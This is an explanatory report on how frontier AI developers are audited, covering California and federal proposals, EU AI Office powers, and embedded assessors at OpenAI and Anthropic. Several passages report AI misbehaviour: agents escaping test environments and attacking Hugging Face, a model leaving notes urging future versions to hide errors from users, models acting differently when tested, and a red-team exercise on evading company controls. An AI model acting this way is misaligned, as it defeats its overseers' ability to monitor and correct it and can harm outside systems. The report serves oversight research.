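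Two further recommendations deal with this pressure. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the report proposes that the state could revoke the licence of an organisation that lacks independence or technical expertise, and suggests that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself, so that developers no longer hire them. Rif Saurous of the evaluator METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs so that they can keep working with them. Revoking a licence is a drastic response to pressure that may show only in milder wording or a question the auditor doesn't ask. If the state makes the next appointment, the auditor has less reason to please the developer. A field experiment in Gujarat, described in a later section, tested assignment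 together with other changes to auditors' incentives.

Other recommended measures would affect audits less directly. Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of the current 15 days, and the state could order the shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees, some of whom know things that an auditor wouldn't find in a log. A surcharge on auditors' fees would help pay for CalCompute, a planned public cloud computing service.

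None of this is binding without legislation. Legislators could propose new bills from 7 December 2026, and bills that pass next year will go to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra. He supported funding for CalCompute during his campaign, but that does not mean he supports compulsory audits.

### A federal bill that asks about adequacy

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925 in the US House of Representatives) would have auditors judge whether a developer's safeguards keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, a judgment that Illinois mostly leaves to the developer.

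At Northmere, perfect approval records would no longer be enough to satisfy the auditor, who might accept the two-person rule for a model that writes advertising copy but reject it for one that can plan an attack on a power grid.

As in any adequacy audit, someone would have to decide how much risk is tolerable. Without a shared threshold, one auditor could pass a developer that another would fail on the same evidence, and the developer would have a strong incentive to seek the more lenient auditor. A compliance audit against a precise rule would be more predictable.

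The bill could also affect audits in Illinois. Under the section on federal law described above, Illinois can accept compliance with a federal scheme in place of its own if the federal scheme has equivalent or stricter audits and incident reporting. If the federal law also met the remaining conditions, a federal adequacy audit could replace the Illinois compliance audit for developers that choose it. A developer that made this choice and then broke the federal rules would also violate the Illinois Act.

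H.R. 9925 is still a proposal. If it hasn't become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. In September, CalMatters judged federal regulation unlikely because President Trump wanted to speed up AI development. Of these schemes, only the Illinois audit has a date on which a frontier developer must hire an auditor, and that date is more than a year away.

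## The European Union: the regulator as auditor

In the European Union, the AI Office can examine frontier AI developers and order them to make changes. The Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties did. This makes the EU the best current test of whether a state can audit AI companies itself.

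### How the Act's duties became a baseline

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists the main duties. Developers must test these models, including by trying to break them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from cyberattack.

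The Act doesn't settle, for example, whether one approval per copy is enough to protect a model's weights.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025, gives more detail. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is for developers of models with systemic risk. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes the chapter as a minimum standard of practice.

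Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Euronews (2025) reports that Meta refused, claiming that the Code restricts innovation. Nvidia isn't on the list, so four of the six companies that signed the White House Accord have accepted the European safety chapter. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers, aren't on the list either.

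A signatory has to write two main documents. The first is a safety framework for the whole company. As a sample from the evaluator METR (2025) illustrates, it describes how the company identifies and analyses risks, how it sorts them into tiers, when it accepts the risk that remains, and what security it applies. The second is a model report, which applies the framework to one model and explains why the company thinks that model is safe enough to release. The AI Office gets both documents unredacted, while officials in Illinois will see only what the developer has not redacted.

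Signatories to the Code must also state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state. Suppose Northmere, the fictional developer from the previous section, signs the Code. If its storage system accepts two approvals from accounts that belong to one employee, an auditor can find that it fails to meet the Code, because one dishonest insider could take the weights.

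The Code provides less of a shared baseline for risk tolerance. Each developer still defines its own tiers and decides what risk is acceptable, so two signatories could both follow the Code and accept quite different chances of a disaster.

### When a signatory needs outside evaluators

Signatories must have independent outside evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, unless a model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing*, 2025). The evaluators must have technical expertise and follow strict security rules. They get adequate access to the model, which can include its internal activations, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards.

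This is much deeper access than an ordinary customer has. But the developer recruits the evaluators, who test the model and don't audit the company. The second exception could matter if many developers want the same few evaluators in the same month, since a developer that asks late may find nobody available even after searching in good faith.

### What a developer outside the Code must show

Meta still has to comply with the Act. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), from the non-profit site artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that developers can show compliance by other appropriate methods. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that a company compare its own measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps. It also warns that developers that have not signed the Code may get more requests for information and access, because the AI Office will know less about how they work.

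In practice, even companies that rejected the Code are therefore measured against it, though they have more room to argue. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has described outside testing of very capable models as an obligation of the Act itself, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). But the detailed rule on external evaluators is in the Code, so a company like Meta could argue that thorough internal testing satisfies the Act. No court has yet decided the point.

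### The Commission's powers, from a letter to a fine

The Commission's powers come from Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 of the Act. It would normally use them in the order below.

| Step | Legal basis | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Article 91 | Demand the developer's documentation and anything else needed to assess compliance | The request states its purpose, legal basis and deadline |
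| Evaluation | Article 92 | Examine the model, directly or through appointed experts | The information is insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate |
| Corrective measures | Article 93(1)(a) and (b) | Require compliance with the general duties, or measures to reduce a systemic risk | For risk reduction, an evaluation that raised serious and substantiated concern |
| Market restriction | Article 93(1)(c) | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The step is necessary and appropriate |
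| Fine | Article 101 | Impose up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | An intentional or negligent breach, after the developer has had a chance to respond |

Before each of the first three steps, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. Under Article 91, it could then ask Northmere for its approval records, and Northmere would have to supply them. A developer can be fined separately for incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office would still rely on records that Northmere chose and compiled.

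An evaluation under Article 92 can go much further. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, the Commission can demand access to the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, at any level of access the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging of what the evaluators do, which makes it harder for the company to prepare its model or staff for the evaluators' questions.

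With access to the hosting infrastructure, the AI Office could probably check for itself whether Northmere's storage system enforces two approvals. But the articles don't mention interviewing staff or visiting offices, so the AI Office could miss a workaround that left no record. It has a whistleblower tool, but an engineer who knew about the workaround would have to use it.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, choosing them from a standing list, from its scientific panel or through a procurement procedure. The developer can object to an expert, with reasons, but doesn't make the appointment. When judging independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, and any contracts with this developer or others over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert. Because few people are qualified,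 the Commission may have to choose between an experienced evaluator with recent clients in the industry and a more independent one who needs months to learn the job.

As written, Article 93 lets the Commission demand measures against a systemic risk only after its own evaluation has raised serious concern, but oddly doesn't set that condition for restricting or recalling a model. A developer can also offer commitments during the dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding. Such binding commitments are close to a corrective action plan, which Illinois doesn't require. If the developer breaks them, the Commission can reopen the closed case.

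The implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market even before it opens proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman publicly raised the possibility of recalling models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The maximum European fine for Northmere, with revenue of $900 million, would be $27 million, about the same as the largest Illinois penalty for its nine unapproved copies ($25 million). For a company with turnover of $50 billion, the European maximum rises to $1.5 billion, while the Illinois caps do not change. The Commission must take a developer's commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount. Before imposing a fine, it must send the developer preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court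 of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### The first requests and what followed

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. The AI Office titled them "Simple request for information", although Article 91 obliges the developer to answer. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, which must be too late, because Borak (2026) had already reported on the requests on the 26th in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

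Mondaq describes two sets of requests from the Commission. One, sent to developers of some of the most advanced models, covered security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. The other, sent to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, covered those summaries and copyright. The Commission named none of the recipients. Virkkunen said the Commission had not asked every developer because it was already in close dialogue with some of them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

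On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic a further round of questions, this time about incidents in which AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. (A later section covers the largest, the July attack on the model-hosting company Hugging Face.) Both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but Virkkunen told ECO and other journalists that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. That is a serious problem for any supervisor that depends on developers' own reports.

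The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The answers reportedly arrived on 24 November, but the source for that date, *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, is an article on KultureGeek, a minor technology site.

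On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Some reports in October had called this an investigation, but neither company was yet facing formal proceedings or a fine.

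The Commission may also face a legal fight over whether the Act covers these incidents. The models were in testing, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers contest the Act's reach. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. If that is right, the AI Office can act on a badly sealed test environment only after a model has escaped. Bloomberg's sources made a better case for early supervision, arguing that the escapes could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The California and Illinois laws avoid some of this trouble by expressly covering models that developers use only in-house.

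### What the public sees

The public sees little of this. Developers send documents to the AI Office through EU SEND, which the European Commission uses to keep them confidential. The Code asks signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and lets them leave out sensitive details. Once proceedings begin, the Commission must protect business secrets in the documents it obtains.

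So far, the public has learned about the AI Office's work mostly from interviews, press briefings and leaks. If the AI Office reads Northmere's documents and finds nothing wrong, outsiders may never learn about the review, and an insurer gets no conclusion to rely on. An Illinois developer, by contrast, will have to publish at least a redacted audit report.

### Should the state do the audits itself?

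*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein et al., 2024) makes the main argument for public auditors, drawing on nine auditing regimes, mostly in high-risk industries. It concludes that the right division of work between public and private auditors depends on the level of risk, the sensitivity of the information, and the difficulty of verifying a company's claims. All three are high for advanced AI. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, most of the victims will have had no say in choosing the auditor. An auditor who sees the weights or learns how to bypass the safeguards has information that a hostile state would want. A private auditor also loses little business by being careless when readers can't tell a careful audit from a careless one.

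Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical evaluations, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Private firms under public oversight could handle tests that only send queries to a model, as well as audits of governance and security, which are well established in other industries. At Northmere, public evaluators would test whether the newest model can help design a pathogen, and a private firm would check the approvals for copying weights.

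The EU has the legal authority for this work. The AI Office can get employee-level access, pays its own staff, and doesn't need Northmere to hire it again next year. But Stein and colleagues estimated that a jurisdiction as large as the EU could need hundreds of employees for the job. The AI Office had 140 staff by June 2026, 40 of them working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Those 40 people have to read every covered developer's frameworks, model reports and incident reports before they can evaluate anything. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports them, but its members aren't full-time inspectors. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, is now Lead Scientific Adviser.

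Supporters of private auditors think this shortage will last. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark argue that legislatures and regulators lack the specialised knowledge to turn public demands into technical rules. They propose that governments set the goals and license private regulators, which developers would have to hire. Competition would reward regulators that find better methods. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has an interest in how regulation turns out, but the point about expertise is hard to dismiss because developers can pay an experienced evaluator far more than a public body can.

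The first months of enforcement also lend some support to the objection about speed. The attack on Hugging Face took place in July, and the Commission was still reading answers in early December. Developers may release several models in that time. Google DeepMind and Anthropic make a similar argument about standards, saying that industry practices can evolve quickly alongside government oversight (Borak, 2026, *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*).

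But much of the delay comes from the procedure a state must follow before it punishes a company, and private auditors don't punish anyone. It would be fairer to compare how long regulators and private auditors take to establish the facts. There is little evidence on this, because the AI Office hasn't announced any evaluation of a model under Article 92. Private audits aren't obviously quick either, since Illinois sets no deadline for the auditor's report.

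The objection about capacity seems stronger than the one about speed. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, signatories including the computer scientist Stuart Russell complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results. They are asking for better enforcement of the existing rules, and the existing powers would allow much of it if the AI Office had enough people.

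Appointed experts could help because they would bring private expertise but work for the Commission, and the company under examination would no longer pick and pay them. Political pressure would remain, however. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings could increase tensions. A Commission that is also dealing with Washington on trade has reasons unrelated to the evidence to delay a finding against OpenAI. A private auditor would have different reasons to be lenient, so it helps if the Commission and the auditor don't depend on each other.

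Articles 91 to 93 don't require the Commission to examine each developer on a schedule, so Northmere could go for years without an evaluation if its paperwork looked good and nothing went visibly wrong. A yearly private audit of security and governance, with the full report going to the AI Office, would fit the division of work that Stein and colleagues recommend and leave the 40 safety staff more time for the models. The AI Act doesn't require such audits of frontier developers, although the EU already requires yearly independent audits of large online platforms under another law.

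## Outside assessors working inside AI companies

The EU's AI Office can demand the same access to a model that the developer's own employees have, but it hasn't announced any evaluation yet. A few private organisations have negotiated some of that access with the developers. Their staff work as embedded assessors, spending weeks or months inside a company and using some of its internal systems. No law requires these arrangements, so the contract determines what the assessors can see, whom they can talk to and what they can publish.

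### From testing models to examining companies

Outside assessors used to see a model mainly in the last weeks before its release. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI says it gave assessors early checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) of its o3 model and the versions it was considering for launch. Across the industry, the time assessors had for such tests ranged from less than a week to more than 20 working days.

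OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says this work is meant to confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence to them. According to a summary by the marketing company Stan Ventures, assessors signed confidentiality agreements and OpenAI reviewed their drafts to keep out proprietary or risky information. OpenAI paid them in money or subsidised computing power, regardless of what they found. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) still dealt with how to design good tests of a model's capabilities and safeguards.

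According to its *Scheming research*, Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage in July. It compared the model with other recent models and with pre-release checkpoints.

A test near launch can miss what a model did during training. While being trained, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes that advised its future versions to hide errors from users. OpenAI published this itself, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An outside assessor who only questions the finished model might never learn about the notes.

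Models can also behave better when they recognise a test. A paper listed in Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* argues that evaluators therefore need to examine the model's internals as well as its answers. Training data matters for a similar reason. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* gives an example from John Steidley of Palisade Research, which also tests models. A model may do well on a test of whether it resists shutdown because the developer trained it for that test, and an assessor needs the training records to find out.

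METR moved closer to examining Anthropic itself in 2025, when it reviewed the company's report on the risk of sabotage by its model. The reviewers started from Anthropic's written argument about the risk, so they could challenge the reasoning as well as the test results, but they depended on Anthropic for most of the facts.

METR went further with its Frontier Risk Report of 19 May 2026. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra led the work, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI took part. The podcaster Robert Wiblin calls it the first systematic study of what newly trained models could get away with inside the companies that built them, before outsiders know the models exist. For one part of the study, a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic. His job was to imagine he was an evil version of Claude, Anthropic's model, and work out how to start a "rogue AI deployment" (running copies of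 the model outside the company's control) without getting caught.

An exercise like this tests the company more than the model, and it gives Anthropic information that a list of test scores would not. If the tester finds a way out, Anthropic has a gap in its controls, whether or not any current Claude would use it. Failing to find one is weaker evidence that the controls work, because three weeks isn't long and a future model may be better at this than he is.

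### The September pledges and the fight over publication

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators with employee-level access. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same on 12 September. The companies were under pressure because OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face in July. Apollo Research argued in a blog post on 29 September that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught that kind of incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

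Amodei also said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the contract talks who said that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic replied that the description of it seeking strict control didn't fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

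The companies worry that embedded staff could carry trade secrets to a rival. The concern is reasonable because evaluators routinely work for competing developers, and METR had just worked with four of them on one report. Apollo Research says it already shares sensitive information with as few of its staff as practical. The companies discussed stronger protections, such as having their own employees watch the assessors work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

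Both protections would make the audit worse. An engineer is less likely to mention a problem when a colleague from the company is in the room. The European rules instead let the Commission require a developer to stop logging what evaluators do. A bar on working at two labs would also leave each lab with fewer assessors to choose from, when few people are qualified to begin with. It seems easier to justify, though, because it doesn't affect what the assessors can learn at the first lab.

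The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, the way a company rewards its model during training is valuable to competitors and may also explain why the model lies. One contract that Reuters saw can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. A developer can use such a clause to suppress a finding without disputing it.

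Evaluators may also hold back even when no clause requires it. METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's invitation. They had planned two days there but needed six over three visits, because they noticed gaps in the data and got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report. The two groups also edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI's feedback, and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. To their credit, they disclosed that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their drafting and redaction decisions. Other evaluators might make the same calculation without telling readers.

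In September, evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter: independent control of findings, broad access to the labs and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

While the contracts were still being negotiated, OpenAI fired three employees who had worked on safety, for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information", as CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors. Whatever the reason for the firings, employees may hesitate to tell an assessor anything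 that isn't in the official documents.

### OpenAI's first phase

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. It said the organisations would get access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* also quotes OpenAI as saying the work supports its commitments under the White House Accord. OpenAI seems to be the first developer to turn the September pledges into signed contracts.

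| Organisation | Task | Scope and readers |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Agreed claims, models and periods; two public reports |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training and help find and correct unwanted behaviour | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; Goodfire will also publish findings |
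| METR | Look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed; separately, assess the monitoring | One training run for the first task; the two sides were still discussing the scope of the second |
| Transluce | Assess whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are good enough | In 2027, Transluce plans to study how OpenAI uses the results in release decisions |

The four tasks differ in how close they come to an audit. Goodfire's task looks more like consultancy, because Goodfire will help OpenAI improve the models it examines. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that it "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work". He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is evidence of Goodfire's independence, but an auditor would normally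 have to disclose that a client had tried to buy it.

METR has more freedom to set its own priorities and decide how to search, within the agreed resources. It will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward.) It gets samples of checkpoints from that run, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and records from the systems that monitor the model for misbehaviour. METR's search for problems has no fixed pass-or-fail criterion, so it is an evaluation rather than an audit, even though it takes place inside the company.

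Transluce's plan for 2027 comes closest to an audit of OpenAI itself. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) describes it as a study of how the company decides whether a model is ready for the public. None of the other announced tasks would reveal whether a developer ran excellent tests and then released the model regardless of the results.

None of the announced tasks covers the security of model weights. If OpenAI had the two-person rule for copying weights, all four organisations could complete their tasks without checking whether anyone followed it.

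### Apollo's four claims

Apollo has published the most detail about its contract. Six of its people will work within OpenAI for four months, though it didn't say when they would start. They will look for "subversion", which here means a model's attempts to get around the rules and safeguards that keep it, or its successors, under human control. They will test four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their safeguards. Apollo will see relevant code and data, and the results of training runs with the rewards and whatever reasoning is available. If a model earned a high reward by faking a result and hiding it, this claim would be in trouble.
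2. Strong tests don't bring out subversion, even when the testers are trying to provoke it. Apollo can send its own queries to intermediate checkpoints as well as to selected public and unreleased models.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI used them internally. For this, Apollo needs records of real work, including behaviour that the monitoring systems flagged.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, the reasoning would be detectable.

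The claims are definite enough for Apollo to confirm or refute, unlike many of the company frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored. The claims also depend on one another, and the third can't be much stronger than the fourth. Suppose OpenAI's records show no attempted subversion in six months of internal use. This is reassuring if the monitors reliably catch such attempts, but if they catch only half, a clean record might just mean that the model was careful or the company was lucky.

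The first three claims are also negative, so one clear counterexample can refute any of them, but they can't be proven by any number of clean records. Apollo may be able to say with some confidence that training rewarded subversion, but if it finds no evidence of this, it will have to say something more like "we found no such reward in the runs we examined".

Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining three claims. Each will describe its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions Apollo couldn't assess.

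### What OpenAI can withhold or redact

Apollo's access covers only the claims, models and periods that it and OpenAI have agreed on. Even within those limits, OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. OpenAI agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad, but that promise is hard to enforce, since Apollo would have to judge the motive for withholding something it hasn't seen. Apollo has the right to tell readers which questions it couldn't answer, so large gaps should at least be visible.

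OpenAI can also ask Apollo to redact confidential information from the reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but again not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Suppose Apollo concludes that one training run rewarded a model for hiding failed tests. OpenAI could ask it to remove the examples if they reveal how the company trains its models. The public would still see the conclusion, and Apollo could explain how much harder it is to check without the examples. In Illinois, the developer will describe the redactions in its own audit report. Apollo's arrangement is better in this respect, because the assessor has less reason than the developer to play down what is missing.

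A stricter rule applies to what employees say. Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with them unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was off for nine days in August, Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish what it finds. If it has no access to those records, it can ask OpenAI to confirm the statement. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't publish the engineer's account.

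This rule has some merit, because engineers misremember things and an auditor shouldn't publish gossip as a finding. In an ordinary audit, though, the auditor decides whether several consistent interviews are good enough evidence. Here, even if five engineers independently described the same nine days, Apollo would still need a record or OpenAI's attestation.

### The criticism and OpenAI's reply

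Critics mostly compared the November terms with the "employee-like access" Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees.

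Apollo can interview only employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx argued that interviews help assessors find their blind spots. A list drawn up by the company works badly for this, because nobody may think to include the person who knows about a blind spot. At Northmere, the fictional developer from earlier sections, the list would probably include the head of security, who believes that every copy of the weights has two approvals, but might well omit the engineer who has been bypassing that rule at weekends.

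According to Von Arx, none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. This is a serious gap for anyone studying a company's decisions, since people often discuss a problem in chat well before it appears in a formal document. The argument against access is that chat also contains personal matters and trade secrets. OpenAI could partly address this by giving assessors only the channels about training and safety, or by letting them search for particular incidents.

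Korbak called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to "quietly walk back". He isn't a neutral witness, because OpenAI fired him, but he had been its technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack and knows better than most what such evaluators need. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of organisations but reaches a similar conclusion, pointing out that OpenAI's announcement mentions the Accord and leaves out Altman's much stronger pledge.

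OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list and have a process for getting statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on frontier assurances, said the access was deep and covered the tools and models that matter most for important safety claims.

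For the questions Apollo and METR are studying, training records and unreleased checkpoints are far better evidence than outsiders usually get, and OpenAI had no legal duty to provide them. "Employee-like" was also never a precise term, because few employees of a large company can open every file. But employees can message a colleague without asking permission, and they can follow a problem into a part of the company that nobody agreed on beforehand. The announced terms don't let Apollo do either, so OpenAI has not yet kept its September promise.

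### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic, where the idea began, has moved more slowly. In September it named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but said it was still working out what evaluators could access and how they would report.

Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. With new firms, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while those firms learn how its models operate.

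Anthropic presents this as a period of getting to know each other. A new evaluator may misunderstand an unusual system, but the right to comment would be enough to correct such mistakes. Approval also lets Anthropic block an accurate but embarrassing report, and it applies when a new evaluator most wants to become a trusted one. If Faculty counts as new, Anthropic could veto the first report from its own programme.

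The White House Accord doesn't require the other signatories to let outsiders work inside their companies, so they could satisfy it with the kind of testing OpenAI commissioned for o3. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that without uniform rules, evaluators face a lopsided power dynamic and possible conflicts of interest.

Money adds to the imbalance. In CNBC's report, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked who would pay for all this work and what the business model would be. Most of these evaluators are non-profits, but in January 2026 Apollo became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. A non-profit can also depend on a developer, because it needs the developer's permission to study the newest models.

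### How the contracts compare with the principles

Apollo published its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* on 30 September, almost seven weeks before OpenAI announced the contracts. The principles focus on assessments that test definite claims and publish the results. Apollo also asks for employee-level access, including all useful data, logs and documentation, even where a developer might prefer to hide something unfavourable. OpenAI set out its own principles in September.

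| Question | What Apollo and other evaluators ask for | OpenAI's principles | Apollo's contract with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can assessors see? | Everything useful that an employee could see | Scope and access that both sides agree on before testing | Relevant material for four claims, with three grounds for withholding it |
| Who controls the conclusions? | The assessor | The assessor | Apollo |
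| What can the public read? | Results for each claim | Methods and conflicts of interest, but not sensitive information | Methods, conclusions and limitations; OpenAI can ask for redactions of the evidence |

The contract follows OpenAI's principles almost completely. It also meets Apollo's principles on testing definite claims, reporting in public and controlling the conclusions, the points in dispute in early October. Apollo compromised mainly on access. Apollo calls the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights, and it got OpenAI's permission to explain the limits of its work publicly.

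That was probably a sensible trade for a first contract. If an assessor can describe its restrictions, others can judge how far to trust the report and press for more access next time. An assessor with wider access but no right to mention what it didn't see could easily mislead its readers. But OpenAI can still influence Apollo's conclusions, without editing the report, by choosing which models, months and people Apollo gets to examine.

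### The assurance level

Apollo's engagement has several features of AAL-2, the moderate level on Brundage and colleagues' scale. It lasts four months, gives a partial view inside key systems, and includes training records, monitoring records and some interviews. On training incentives in particular, Apollo should be able to rely mostly on direct evidence instead of OpenAI's statements.

But it reaches that level only for a few claims about one kind of risk. AAL-2 also calls for interviews across departments and for records of the company's decisions and use of computing power. An insurer that wanted to know whether OpenAI as a whole follows its safety framework would get little more than AAL-1 assurance from Apollo's reports. The reports fall well short of AAL-3, which requires the authority to examine any system, process or decision.

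METR's search is similarly deep and narrow. One training run also produces so many records that a random sample would probably miss a few cases of sabotage, just as a sample of weight copies would probably miss a single unapproved one. METR can improve the odds by searching where trouble seems likely, but in practice it would have to use AI tools to read that much text, and these tools make mistakes. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues note in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that the investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied on AI agents to find harmful actions and acknowledged that the method had limitations and biases.

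Chen and colleagues add that the field hasn't settled what a good evaluation is. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the specific test settings. More access helps, because assessors can see from records of internal use what a model did in real work. But even an assessor with full access to OpenAI's systems would have no reliable way to show that a model will behave well in the future.

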